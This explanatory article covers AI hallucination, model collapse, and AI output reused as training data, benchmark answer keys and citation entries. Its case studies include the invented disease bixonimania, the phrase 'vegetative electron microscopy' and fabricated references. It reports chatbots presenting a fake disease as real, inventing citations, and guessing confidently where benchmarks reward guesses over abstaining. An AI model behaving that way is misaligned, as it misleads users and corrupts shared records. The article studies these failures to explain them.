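# Hallucination and model collapse when AI output is reused as benchmark data and ground truth

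## How AI output becomes ground truth

A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text how to continue a text plausibly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to write web pages, label data, and draft or check the answers to tests. Developers then train later models on some of this output, or score later models against it, and may take its mistakes for fact. Reuse in training changes the model, while reuse in evaluation changes the measure by which people judge it, which can make a good model look worse than it is.

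### Terms

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement that a model produces. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave the wrong title and the wrong year. The dissertation dates from 2001, but DeepSeek's answer placed it at Harvard in 2005 and Llama's at MIT in 2007.

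*Ground truth* is the data that developers treat as correct when they train or score a model, whether or not it is. If a radiologist misreads an X-ray and labels it "pneumonia", that label is still ground truth for a program learning to read X-rays. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as SimpleQA's 4,326 short factual questions, that people use to compare models. The *answer key* holds the reference answers. If it gives "2005" as the year of Kalai's dissertation, the key for that item is wrong, because the correct answer is "2001". A *held-out test set* consists of examples that developers keep out of training, so that a good score reflects more than memory. For example, the maker of a spam filter might train it on 9,000 emails and test it on another 1,000.

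*Synthetic data* are data that a model produced. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) gives the example of artificial patient records, which researchers use when privacy rules prevent access to real ones. An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades or labels other models' answers. If the reference answer is "2001" and a model answers "he finished in the first year of the new century", a judge can mark the answer correct, whereas a program that compares character strings would not.

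### Why models hallucinate

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then adjust it towards helpful and accurate answers in post-training. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that pretraining pushes a model towards false statements, or hallucinations, even when the training text contains no errors.

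Their proof compares writing a valid answer with the easier task of recognising one. A model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so anyone can turn it into a classifier by calling "valid" whatever scores above a threshold. Test this classifier on a half-and-half mixture of valid answers and random errors, and its mistakes put a floor under the model's own:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

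Here |V| is the number of valid answers, |E| is the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training data. Pretraining tends to keep δ small. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small too, and a model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones must often generate false ones. Unlike spelling, birthdays follow no pattern that a model can learn, so its errors depend on how often each birthday appears in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays there appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It makes few errors on capital cities, which appear very often.

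Post-training only partly corrects this. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only help a model's score. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model therefore scores two percentage points higher on accuracy, despite making almost three times as many errors. The paper also reviews ten influential benchmarks, of which only one gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and that one gives very little.

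*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents two rivals to this account. One is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every input. The other is the view that post-training on human ratings teaches models to please people, since raters prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI argues that hallucination is not inevitable, because a model can always abstain. This conflicts with the proof less than it seems to, because Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch with the true answer, so "I don't know" would presumably count as hallucination too.

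When a model is pushed to guess, it produces a specific date or title rather than a vague one, so its errors look just like entries in an answer key.

### The training loop

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for a short biography of Kalai and posts the result, including the false "2005", on a website. A crawler, a program that collects web pages in bulk, stores the page, and a developer includes it in the training text of a new model. That training makes the new model more likely to repeat "2005", and someone posts its answer too. A company can also store its chatbot's answers and train on them directly.

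Each round of this loop is a generation. The next model may come from a different developer, and Wu and colleagues point out that its training data may mix real text with the output of several models from several earlier generations. One concern is errors in single facts, and another is model collapse, a general degradation over generations of models that learn from earlier models' output.

### The evaluation loop

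Suppose a benchmark builder uses a model's answers to several thousand questions as the answer key, and the model gives the year of Kalai's dissertation as "2005". Once the builder publishes the benchmark, later models score a point for repeating that error but not for the correct answer, "2001". The same thing happens if the output becomes a label on a data point or an entry in a reference database that graders look up.

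An error in the training loop can still be found, since anyone can ask the model for the year and compare its answer with the university's records. An error in the evaluation loop is harder to find because the answer key used for the comparison is wrong. The only sign is a lower score for a model that answered correctly, which looks the same in a results table as a score lowered by a wrong answer. To find the error, someone has to go back to the individual question and check whether the key is right.

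Wrong answer keys make a model's benchmark score differ from its real accuracy by *w*(*r* − *c*), where *w* is the share of items with wrong keys, and *r* and *c* are the rates at which the model gives the key's wrong answer and the true answer on those items. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's items have wrong keys, and models X and Y each answer 80% of the correctly keyed items correctly. On the wrongly keyed items, X repeats the key's error 80% of the time and gives the true answer 10% of the time, while Y does the reverse. X then scores 80% and Y scores 76.5%, but their real accuracies are 76.5% and 80%, so the benchmark ranks them in the wrong order. A model that shares training text with the model that wrote the key is more likely to behave like X.

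The two loops can also connect. Kalai and colleagues observe that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms by their effect on benchmark scores. A wrong answer key therefore mis-scores the finished model and makes the next one slightly more likely to repeat the key's error.

### Where the output enters

Retrieval is the quickest route because it needs no training. A chatbot with web search reads pages while it composes an answer, so a false page can affect answers on the day it goes online. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the pages the chatbots cited through a detector of AI text. The detector classified about 16% of the 19,154 pages whose text they could collect as AI-generated, with shares ranging from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot.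 These figures are probably too low, because the same detector classified as human-written 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written.

Machine labelling is less visible. The same audit drew all of its political and health questions from Search Arena, a collection of about 24,000 queries and conversations with AI search tools. Search Arena's makers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to sort the queries by purpose and compared its labels with human ones on 150 of them. Agreement was strong, at 0.812 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Allaham and Diakopoulos then used the labels to decide which queries to keep. This is careful work by the standards of the field, but it still means that a model's judgement helped choose the questions used to test other models.

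When nobody checks AI-generated labels, their accuracy depends heavily on the model. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models had to classify microbes whose names the researchers had made up. The instructions allowed "NA" for an unknown species, yet 33.6% of the answers assigned a group anyway. The best model did so 0.5% of the time and the worst 92%. A database filled by the worst model would contain plausible entries for organisms that do not exist. Paying people to label data does not guarantee protection either. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that synthetic data have reached the annotations of online crowd workers.

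Machine translation can also make a test's answer key wrong. If a model drops a "not" when translating an English exam question into Hindi, the unchanged key is now wrong. Errors can also enter when maintainers who suspect mistakes in an old key ask a model to recheck it. If they accept the model's answer wherever it disagrees with the key, they remove some human errors and add some of the model's.

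The largest route by volume is web scraping, the bulk collection of pages for training.

### How much of the web is AI-written

Headline estimates of how much web content is AI-generated range from 10% to 50%, largely because the studies count different things. Most of them sample Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that many developers use to train AI models. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) was produced for the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger sample in all languages. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, covers only articles. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the Internet Archive instead of Common Crawl.

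| What the estimate counts | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pages, any language | August 2026 | about 24% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English-only pages | August 2026 | 32.8% | Visokay and colleagues |
| English-language pages | July 2026 | 10% | Bestvater and colleagues |
| English-language pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | over a third | Bestvater and colleagues |
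| New English-language websites | by mid-2025 | about 35% | Dolezal and colleagues |
| New English-language articles, mainly AI-written | early 2026 | 49.9% | Graphite |

For *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Pew Research Center scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI) using Open Pangram, a small language model that its developer trained to recognise AI text. Pew's count of AI pages includes every page that scored 0.2 or above, so it takes in human text with substantial AI editing. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, and most of those must be false positives. Pew ran 62,370 pages through the same company's commercial detector, and the two agreed on 96%. Because most pages are plainly human, the detectors would often agree by chance, and their agreement was 0.61 on a scale that corrects for this. The detectors are also not independent,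 since Visokay and colleagues found that a later version of the commercial one tends to miss the same texts as the open one.

Visokay and colleagues used pages from before 2022 to estimate the detector's false alarms and labelled AI text to estimate its misses, then corrected their count for both. At their settings, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of the old English-only pages and missed 28% of the AI-generated English texts in one test collection. Correcting Pew's 10% for misses at that rate would raise it only to about 14%, still well below the 24% that Visokay and colleagues estimate. The rest of the gap probably comes from the cut-offs and the choice of pages, as Visokay and colleagues leave out those with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Their 24% is the best estimate for the web as a whole, but it should be treated with caution because two teams using the same detector got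 such different results.

A third to a half is a reasonable estimate of the AI share of new text. Pew's figure of "over a third" pools nearly four years of publishing and is based on the 10% to 15% of pages that carry a publication date, which are not a random sample. Graphite's estimate of half has held steady since early 2025. The AI share of all pages can still rise, because new pages are being added to a stock that was once almost entirely human. Visokay and colleagues estimate that this overall share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025.

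These numbers don't measure the AI share of any model's training data. Developers filter and weight what they collect, and AI text is rarer on the best-connected sites (11.6% of pages) than on the least connected (27.5%). AI-written text also isn't necessarily false. Dolezal and colleagues compared 33 monthly samples and found no significant link between the amount of AI text and the rate of factual errors, although a series that short could easily miss a modest effect.

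## An invented disease and a nonsense phrase that AI systems repeated

Researchers can rarely trace a false statement from its first appearance to a chatbot's answer, because few web pages record where their claims come from. They have traced two: bixonimania, a disease that a Swedish team made up, and "vegetative electron microscopy", a phrase that began as a scanning error.

### Bixonimania

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, lectures on how developers build language models. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she recalled that few students, or even people working in AI, knew where the training data come from. She decided to show them by inventing a disease and planting documents about it. The disease, bixonimania, supposedly turned the eyelids pink after too much exposure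 to blue light from screens.

In early 2024 her team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two papers on Preprints.org, a server for research that has not yet been peer-reviewed. The first paper, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), appeared under the invented names Izgubljenovic, Tippet, Thurberg and Deep. Preprints.org received it on 15 April, approved it on 25 April and put it online on 26 April. The second, *Bixonimania* by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), followed on 6 May. Its subtitle ends "an RCT with an r-BS design", where BS is a joke and RCT usually stands for randomised controlled trial.

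The team left many more warnings. The lead author's name translates roughly as "the lying loser", and the university does not exist. The first paper claims that a program detects bixonimania with 92% accuracy, then immediately states that "this entire paper is made up". The participants are "totally made up individuals", and one reference is labelled "Fictional Reference". The authors thank the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery" and a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of a lab on the USS Enterprise.

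All of these are in the body of the paper, however. The abstract describes a disorder that affects about 1 in 90,000 people, and its only oddity is that it gives the range of blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, which is green to red. Anyone who read only the abstract would have seen an ordinary medical summary, and a program that stored only the abstract would have held nothing more.

Chatbots began repeating the claims almost at once. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports answers from April 2024 that the journal Nature collected. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to "excessive exposure to blue light", and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit it. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* adds the search engine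 Perplexity to the list. Some questions named the disease, while others mentioned only discoloured eyelids and blue light.

When Osmanovic Thunström described the symptoms without naming the disease, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. It suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen. A patient with sore eyes was therefore much less likely to hear of the disease than someone who asked about it by name.

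The claim entered the medical literature that November. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, published in the peer-reviewed journal Cureus, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles under the eyes, or periorbital melanosis (POM). Patients with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for mild cases. In discussing why screens might matter, the researchers wrote that "Bixonimania is an emerging form of POM linked to blue light exposure" and cited the second preprint. Their reference list includes the words "r-BS design".

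The Cureus paper repeated none of the preprints' other jokes when it cited them, so its readers had little reason to doubt the disease. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the citation also made language models treat the disease as more credible, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible, but in the interview she doesn't compare chatbot answers from before and after the paper came out.

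Corrections took much longer. In March 2026 ChatGPT described bixonimania to Nature as "probably a made-up, fringe, or pseudoscientific label", but when asked again a few days later it described the disease as real. OpenAI said its technology had become better at giving accurate medical information. After an enquiry from Nature, Cureus retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. *Retraction* (2026), the journal's notice, attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and a loss of confidence in the "accuracy or provenance of the work". The authors disagreed with the decision. Both preprints had been online for almost two years when Preprints.org withdrew the second on 10 April, three days after Nature published its story, and took down the first as well.

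### Training or retrieval

A false page can reach a chatbot's answers through training or through web search, and press accounts of bixonimania tend to blur the two. Smithsonian magazine presents the experiment as a test of models trained on scraped web data. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, attributes the failure to "training data and response generation processes", an explanation the OECD labels as AI-generated. Osmanovic Thunström mentions both Common Crawl and live web access.

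The remedy depends on how the chatbot learned of the disease. If it found the preprint by searching, withdrawing the preprint helps once the search index updates. If the model learned the disease in training, the withdrawal changes nothing until the developer trains a new model or corrects the old one. The two routes also leave different evidence. Druck and Smith (2026) point out in *RAG Collapse* that a model that answers without a search cannot attribute its answer to a particular training document. A model that searches can cite the pages it used.

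The April 2024 answers very likely came from retrieval, because developers usually need months to get from collecting text to releasing a model. The first preprint went online on 26 April, and even the blog posts were only a few weeks old. An invented word can also easily mislead retrieval, because a search for it returns only the pages that its inventors wrote.

Some answers may have had no source. A model could produce Copilot's sentence about an "intriguing and relatively rare condition" from the question alone, just as many models assigned made-up microbes to a group when researchers asked about them. Gemini's answer is harder to explain this way because nothing in the disease's name suggests blue light, but the person asking may have mentioned it.

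By 2026 either route was possible. ChatGPT's answer changed within days, probably because of different search results or randomness in how models generate text, rather than new training. Asking the same question repeatedly with web search switched off would have shown what the model had learned in training. Osmanovic Thunström does not describe such a test.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

In this second case, researchers did test the models directly. "Vegetative electron microscopy" does not exist, though the name resembles scanning electron microscopy, a standard technique for imaging very small surfaces. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace the term to two articles from the 1950s in the journal Bacteriological Reviews. The software that later digitised them read across the gap between two columns and joined "vegetative"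 on the left to "electron" on the right.

Decades later the phrase appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, probably for reasons unrelated to the scans. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so a translator or translation program could easily confuse them.

Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* describes how outsiders caught the error. In November 2022, a pseudonymous Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a paper on removing ibuprofen from wastewater and commented on PubPeer, a site where people discuss published research. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, searched for the phrase and found it in more papers, mostly by authors from Iran. He suspected that an AI model had picked up the phrase from a badly scanned 1959 article, and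 that a network of fraudsters had then copied the machine-written text from paper to paper. By 15 April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had absorbed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them snippets of the original 1950s articles to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In one test of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. The error was still present in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known of each model's training data and identified Common Crawl as the most likely source.

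This is good evidence that the phrase got into the models through training. The evidence that it came from Common Crawl is weaker, because GPT-3 is more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2 and larger models memorise more rare strings, so the data may not be the only reason the two models differ. The prompts were also passages from the articles that the software had garbled. A model that completes such a passage with the wrong words has memorised a bad scan, but it might still write "scanning electron microscopy" when someone asks it to describe an experiment.

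It is also unknown how many of the 22 papers got the phrase from AI. The 2017 and 2019 papers predate GPT-3, so the phrase cannot have come from it in those cases. Mistranslation and copying between papers could account for many of the later ones too. Snoswell and colleagues note that the phrase became more frequent in the 2020s, which is consistent with language models having contributed but does not prove that they did.

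Publishers disagreed about whether the phrase was an error. Springer Nature retracted the wastewater paper in 2024, citing concerns about a group of articles that included compromised peer review and "nonstandard phrases". MDPI changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy" in one of its papers. Elsevier at first defended the phrase, which had appeared in a February 2024 paper in its journal Industrial Crops and Products. The paper's senior author was also an editor at the journal. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the editor-in-chief accepted the phrase as a shorter way of conveying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures".

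The defence was poor because the sample was cellulose that bacteria had made from date syrup, not a vegetative structure. It was also risky because a publisher's explanation gives a meaningless term a definition that later authors can cite and later models can learn. Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase a "digital fossil", meaning an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce until it is almost impossible to remove. Common Crawl holds millions of gigabytes, and most commercial developers do not disclose exactly what they trained on, so outsiders cannot easily search for such errors.

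Deleting every training document that contains the phrase would also delete the documents that correct it, including the article by Snoswell and colleagues and the Retraction Watch report. The filter would also have to catch every variant, such as "vegetative electron microscope", which appears in some papers. If it missed those, the error would remain in the training text after most of the explanations of why it is wrong had been removed. Filtering out "bixonimania" would likewise remove the Wikipedia page that now exists about the hoax. A useful filter would have to distinguish pages that use a false term from pages that discuss it, and it would still only catch errors that somebody had already found.

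### Models that retrieve their own writing

People invented bixonimania, and a scanner and probably a translator produced "vegetative electron microscopy". Both cases show how AI systems preserve and spread an error, but not how they create one. Druck and Smith, who work at the marketing firm Graphite, studied a loop in which the model itself writes the pages it later reads. The "RAG" in their title stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering a question using retrieved documents.

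They began with questions such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" and collected the pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews cited in reply. A model then answered each question ten times from those pages. Next, the model expanded one or more of its answers into an online article, and the researchers put the article among the sources for the next round. They did this in three ways:

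| Design | Change in each round | Rounds | Lists of named things: collapsed at start and end | Other open questions: collapsed at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | The model's articles replace all sources | 10 | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One | One article replaces one original source | 20 | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Search | One article joins a pool, from which a search picks the ten most relevant passages | up to 30 | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |

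These figures are for GPT-5.2 Chat, on 101 questions that ask for a list of named things and 57 other open questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding. Collapse here means the ten answers have become essentially the same. A list question counted as collapsed if all ten answers named exactly the same items, and any other question did if GPT-5.2 classified every sampled pair of answers as paraphrases.

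The experiments covered 1,019 questions and also included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across all of them, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. Answers did not collapse in control runs without the model's own articles. The total somewhat overstates the effect, because some questions, including up to a third of the open questions in the table, met the definition of collapse before the loop began.

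Luck partly determined which answers survived. In the Twitch example, one streamer went from appearing in half of the answers to appearing in all of them within five rounds, while another who had appeared often vanished. When Druck and Smith ran the same question nine times, a different set of names survived each time. In a question about the best video games, Half-Life was in all ten answers at the start but had disappeared from them by the end.

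After one round of Replace One, when only one of the five to ten sources was the model's own article, 23% of the list questions had collapsed, compared with 29% when every source was replaced. The model's own articles had a citation rate of 38.9%, compared with 9.4% for original pages that a detector classified as AI-generated and 7.4% for human-written ones.

Quality explains only part of this gap. GPT-5.2 rated the model's own articles as more direct and better organised, but even among sources with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model's own articles had a citation rate of 38.2%, against 13.3% for the originals. Druck and Smith suspect that models favour their own writing, though they cannot tell whether its style or its content leads to the citations. A simpler explanation may be that each article was based on an answer that already combined the other sources,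 so the model can cite it instead of several of them.

The simulations are harsher than the real web because nobody adds new human writing during the loop and every new article answers exactly the question that the model will face again. Druck and Smith did not test whether one model's articles have the same effect on another model, and they do not claim that the collapse is already happening. They report that 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited in January 2026 were AI-generated, and 42.7% in June. Allaham and Diakopoulos put ChatGPT's share at 7.3%, but they used a different detector and asked about politics, health and the environment. Druck and Smith mostly asked for the best products, places and people, which marketers write pages to answer, and they counted pages of mixed human and AI text as AI-generated. Neither figure shows what share of the cited pages ChatGPT wrote from its own earlier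 answers, the kind of page that caused the collapse in the simulations.

Druck and Smith also left out questions with a single correct answer, because a user should want ten identical replies to those. Their results therefore concern lost variety rather than false statements. The same preference could make a model repeat its own factual mistake once someone had published it, but testing that would require a separate experiment with questions whose answers are known.

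## Fabricated references that enter citation databases

The Cureus paper on dark circles cited a real preprint about an invented disease. Other papers cite works that do not exist. In July 2026 the journal PNAS retracted a commentary on the ageing brain because most of its dozen or so references matched nothing in public databases. *谁的锅* (李 and 梅, 2026), a Chinese article on such retractions, reports that the commentary's authors used Microsoft's Copilot to turn a list of PubMed IDs, numbers that each identify a real medical paper, into formatted references. Copilot returned plausible references to papers that did not exist, and the authors submitted them without checking.

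References are a good place to measure hallucination because a cited paper either exists or does not. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. They took the papers from three preprint servers and from PubMed Central, a library of peer-reviewed biomedical articles, where they sampled a random tenth of recent papers.

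### How the audit works

A program extracts the title of each reference and searches for it in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogues of research. It accepts any record whose title is close enough. This matched 95.1% of the references.

Most of the other 4.9% were not fabrications. When Zhao and colleagues checked examples by hand, they mainly found non-academic sources and titles that the program had extracted badly. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to identify the non-academic sources, then excluded them, which left 2.33% unmatched. Extracting the titles again and repeating the search reduced this to 1.54%.

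In the last stage, Zhao and colleagues searched Google Scholar, which covers more works than either catalogue. They accepted a reference if Google Scholar returned a clearly matching record, or if it consistently showed that several papers had cited a work with that title. References that also failed this test made up the final unmatched pool.

Even that pool contains real works, such as reports that no major database indexes, so Zhao and colleagues do not call any single reference fabricated. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they treat that earlier level as the ordinary error rate and count only the excess above it. For example, if 1% of references were unmatched in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025, the estimated fabrication rate for 2025 would be 0.4%. An estimated 29% of that year's unmatched references (0.4/1.4) would then be fabricated, but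 the method cannot identify which ones.

The estimate depends on the ordinary error rate staying the same after 2022. That rate might have risen if, for instance, catalogues are slow to add new publications, because recent papers cite more of them. The Google Scholar search should find many of these missing publications. Zhao and colleagues also found more excess references in the arXiv subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), and they found the same pattern across individual papers. Slow indexing would not obviously produce that pattern, although fields that use AI heavily may also cite newer work.

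### What the audit found

The excess grew most steeply from mid-2024, about eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. By August 2025 it had reached these levels:

| Collection | Main subjects | Papers audited | Fabricated share of references | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
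| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The monthly figure for PubMed Central appears to be scaled up from the sample to the whole library, since 0.27% of the sampled references would be well under a thousand a month. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 fabricated references in the four collections for 2025, assuming the trends continued to December.

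Fabricated references are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, but the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.1. SSRN had more of the heavily affected papers, with corresponding rises of 7.4 and 2.0 points. The typical affected paper is therefore otherwise normal, with one or two false entries in a long reference list, probably because the author accepted a chatbot's mixture of real and invented suggestions.

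Papers with fabricated references tended to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last-named authors had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those of comparable papers. The fabricated references often credit well-known people, whose names make them look more credible to a reviewer. Many of the named authors match no real researcher, but those who do have published 69% more papers than authors in comparable real references.

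Screening by arXiv's moderators let through an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and found a fabrication rate of 2.2% by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Moderators do not routinely check reference lists, so they probably rejected these manuscripts for other faults.

Peer review also removed few suspect references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references with their published versions and found that 85.3% of those references remained. Some may be real works the search missed, which a journal would have no reason to remove, so the survival rate of true fabrications could be somewhat lower. A journal's standing offered limited protection. Rates were markedly lower in the top tenth of biomedical journals by impact and markedly higher in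 the bottom tenth, with no clear trend in between.

### How a citation becomes evidence that a paper exists

Google Scholar builds part of its catalogue from reference lists. If a paper cites a work that Google Scholar cannot find, the work can still get an entry based only on the citation. This is useful for old theses and technical reports that never went online, but it also means a fabricated title can get an entry.

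*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports that Google Scholar listed "Distraction-based attack prompts: An effective jail-breaking method for llms", supposedly by Chen, Kumar and Yang in the 2024 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). At least two later papers cite it. The proceedings contain no such paper, and the researchers could not find one with a similar title anywhere else.

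Consider a program that approves a reference if it finds the publication itself or at least two papers that cite it. A chatbot invents the article "Screen Light and Sleep in Night-Shift Nurses", and four papers cite it one after another:

| Citing paper | Earlier citations that the program finds | Result | Citations once the paper is out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Flagged, but the journal publishes it anyway | 1 |
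| B | 1 | Flagged, but the journal publishes it anyway | 2 |
| C | 2 | Approved | 3 |
| D | 3 | Approved | 4 |

Nobody produced the cited article at any point from paper A to paper D. The program approves the reference only because two journals ignored its earlier warnings, and each approval adds a citation that makes the next approval more certain. Citations are good evidence that a work exists if the citing authors have read it, but not if they copied the reference from one another or from a chatbot.

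Zhao and colleagues use the same kind of rule in their last stage. It sensibly avoids flagging real but obscure works, and before 2023 it would rarely have gone wrong. Now it is most likely to leave out the fabrications that have spread furthest. A program could ignore citations made after 2022, but that would not help with works supposedly published since then.

In the audit, Zhao and colleagues also counted references that match no real publication that they could find but already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. The rate of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. Some must be real works that no catalogue holds, but those existed before 2024 too, so they can hardly explain the rise.

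Anyone who checks references against a citation database uses it like an answer key, so a fabricated entry acts as a wrong answer in that key. The entry would mislead a person who looked no further than the search result as easily as it would mislead a program.

Ordinary mistakes spread the same way. Sakai and colleagues found that a database entry for a 2019 OpenAI report had an incorrect identifier, which had spread to hundreds of later citations. They recommend taking references from primary sources. For the supposed jailbreaking paper, that would be the ACL's own archive, where it is easy to see that the paper is missing.

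### Two smaller studies that checked by hand

Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at three leading conferences on language technology: ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Their program selected references that mentioned arXiv or an ACL venue and compared the titles with four databases. It measured similarity as

1 − *d* / max(|*s*₁|, |*s*₂|)

where *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, and |*s*₁| and |*s*₂| are their lengths. References scoring below 0.9 against every title became candidates. An 80-character title could thus contain eight wrong characters and still pass.

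This produced 4,104 candidates in 2,950 papers, which the researchers then searched for by hand, stopping at the first fabrication in each paper. They counted a reference as fabricated if they found no such work, or if they found a similar one but at least two details, such as the authors and page numbers, matched no reliable source. Only 295 of the papers (10%) contained a fabricated reference, so Zhao and colleagues were right not to treat every unmatched reference as fabricated. The share was about 5% among papers with a single candidate and 77% among those with four or more.

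The number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, had 154 of the 275, which was 3.7% of its papers.

In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) studied computing education using the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). They took references from papers published since 2021 and checked two groups. In the first, the title matched an ACM publication but the authors did not. In the second, the reference seemed to cite a computing-education venue but the title matched nothing. Among the 464 candidates, they confirmed 30 fabricated references in 14 papers, all published in 2025 or 2026. At the field's main conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

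| | Zhao and colleagues | Sakai and colleagues | Denny and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2.5 million | 17,842 | 5,225 |
| References | 111 million | 741,656 | 113,588 |
| Evidence of fabrication | Unmatched titles above the earlier rate | Hand search of candidates | Hand search, plus details that are provably false |
| Result | 146,932 references estimated for 2025 | 295 papers | 30 references in 14 papers |

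The totals are not comparable because the two smaller studies searched only for certain kinds of reference, so their counts are minimums. Denny and colleagues, for example, looked closely at only 904 of the 73,968 references that matched no ACM publication. Both studies add to the audit by confirming, reference by reference, that the fabrications are real and increasing.

The computing-education study also includes fabricated references that the audit would miss. Of the study's 30 fabricated references, 13 were wholly invented and 17 attached false authors, and sometimes a false year or venue, to a real title. One gave the correct title, conference and identifier of a 2023 paper on AI code generation but credited it to three prominent researchers who had not written it. Zhao and colleagues' method would accept all 17 because it matches only titles. They consider such cases minor compared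 with their total. Denny and colleagues deliberately looked for mismatched authors, so 17 in 30 is not a typical share, but it suggests that the audit misses a considerable number.

Checking the authors as well causes new false alarms. Of the 828 mismatches that Denny and colleagues classified, the largest group, 229, came from errors in the ACM's data. In one case the printed paper correctly named "Chesñevar", but the database had "Ches nevar". A program that treated the database as correct would have attributed the error to the paper's author.

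Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method also works less well for niche venues, heavily mathematical papers and fields that leave titles out of references. It cannot detect when a real paper is cited for a claim the paper does not make. They believe this error is more common than an invented title and much harder to find.

### Whether the references return to the models

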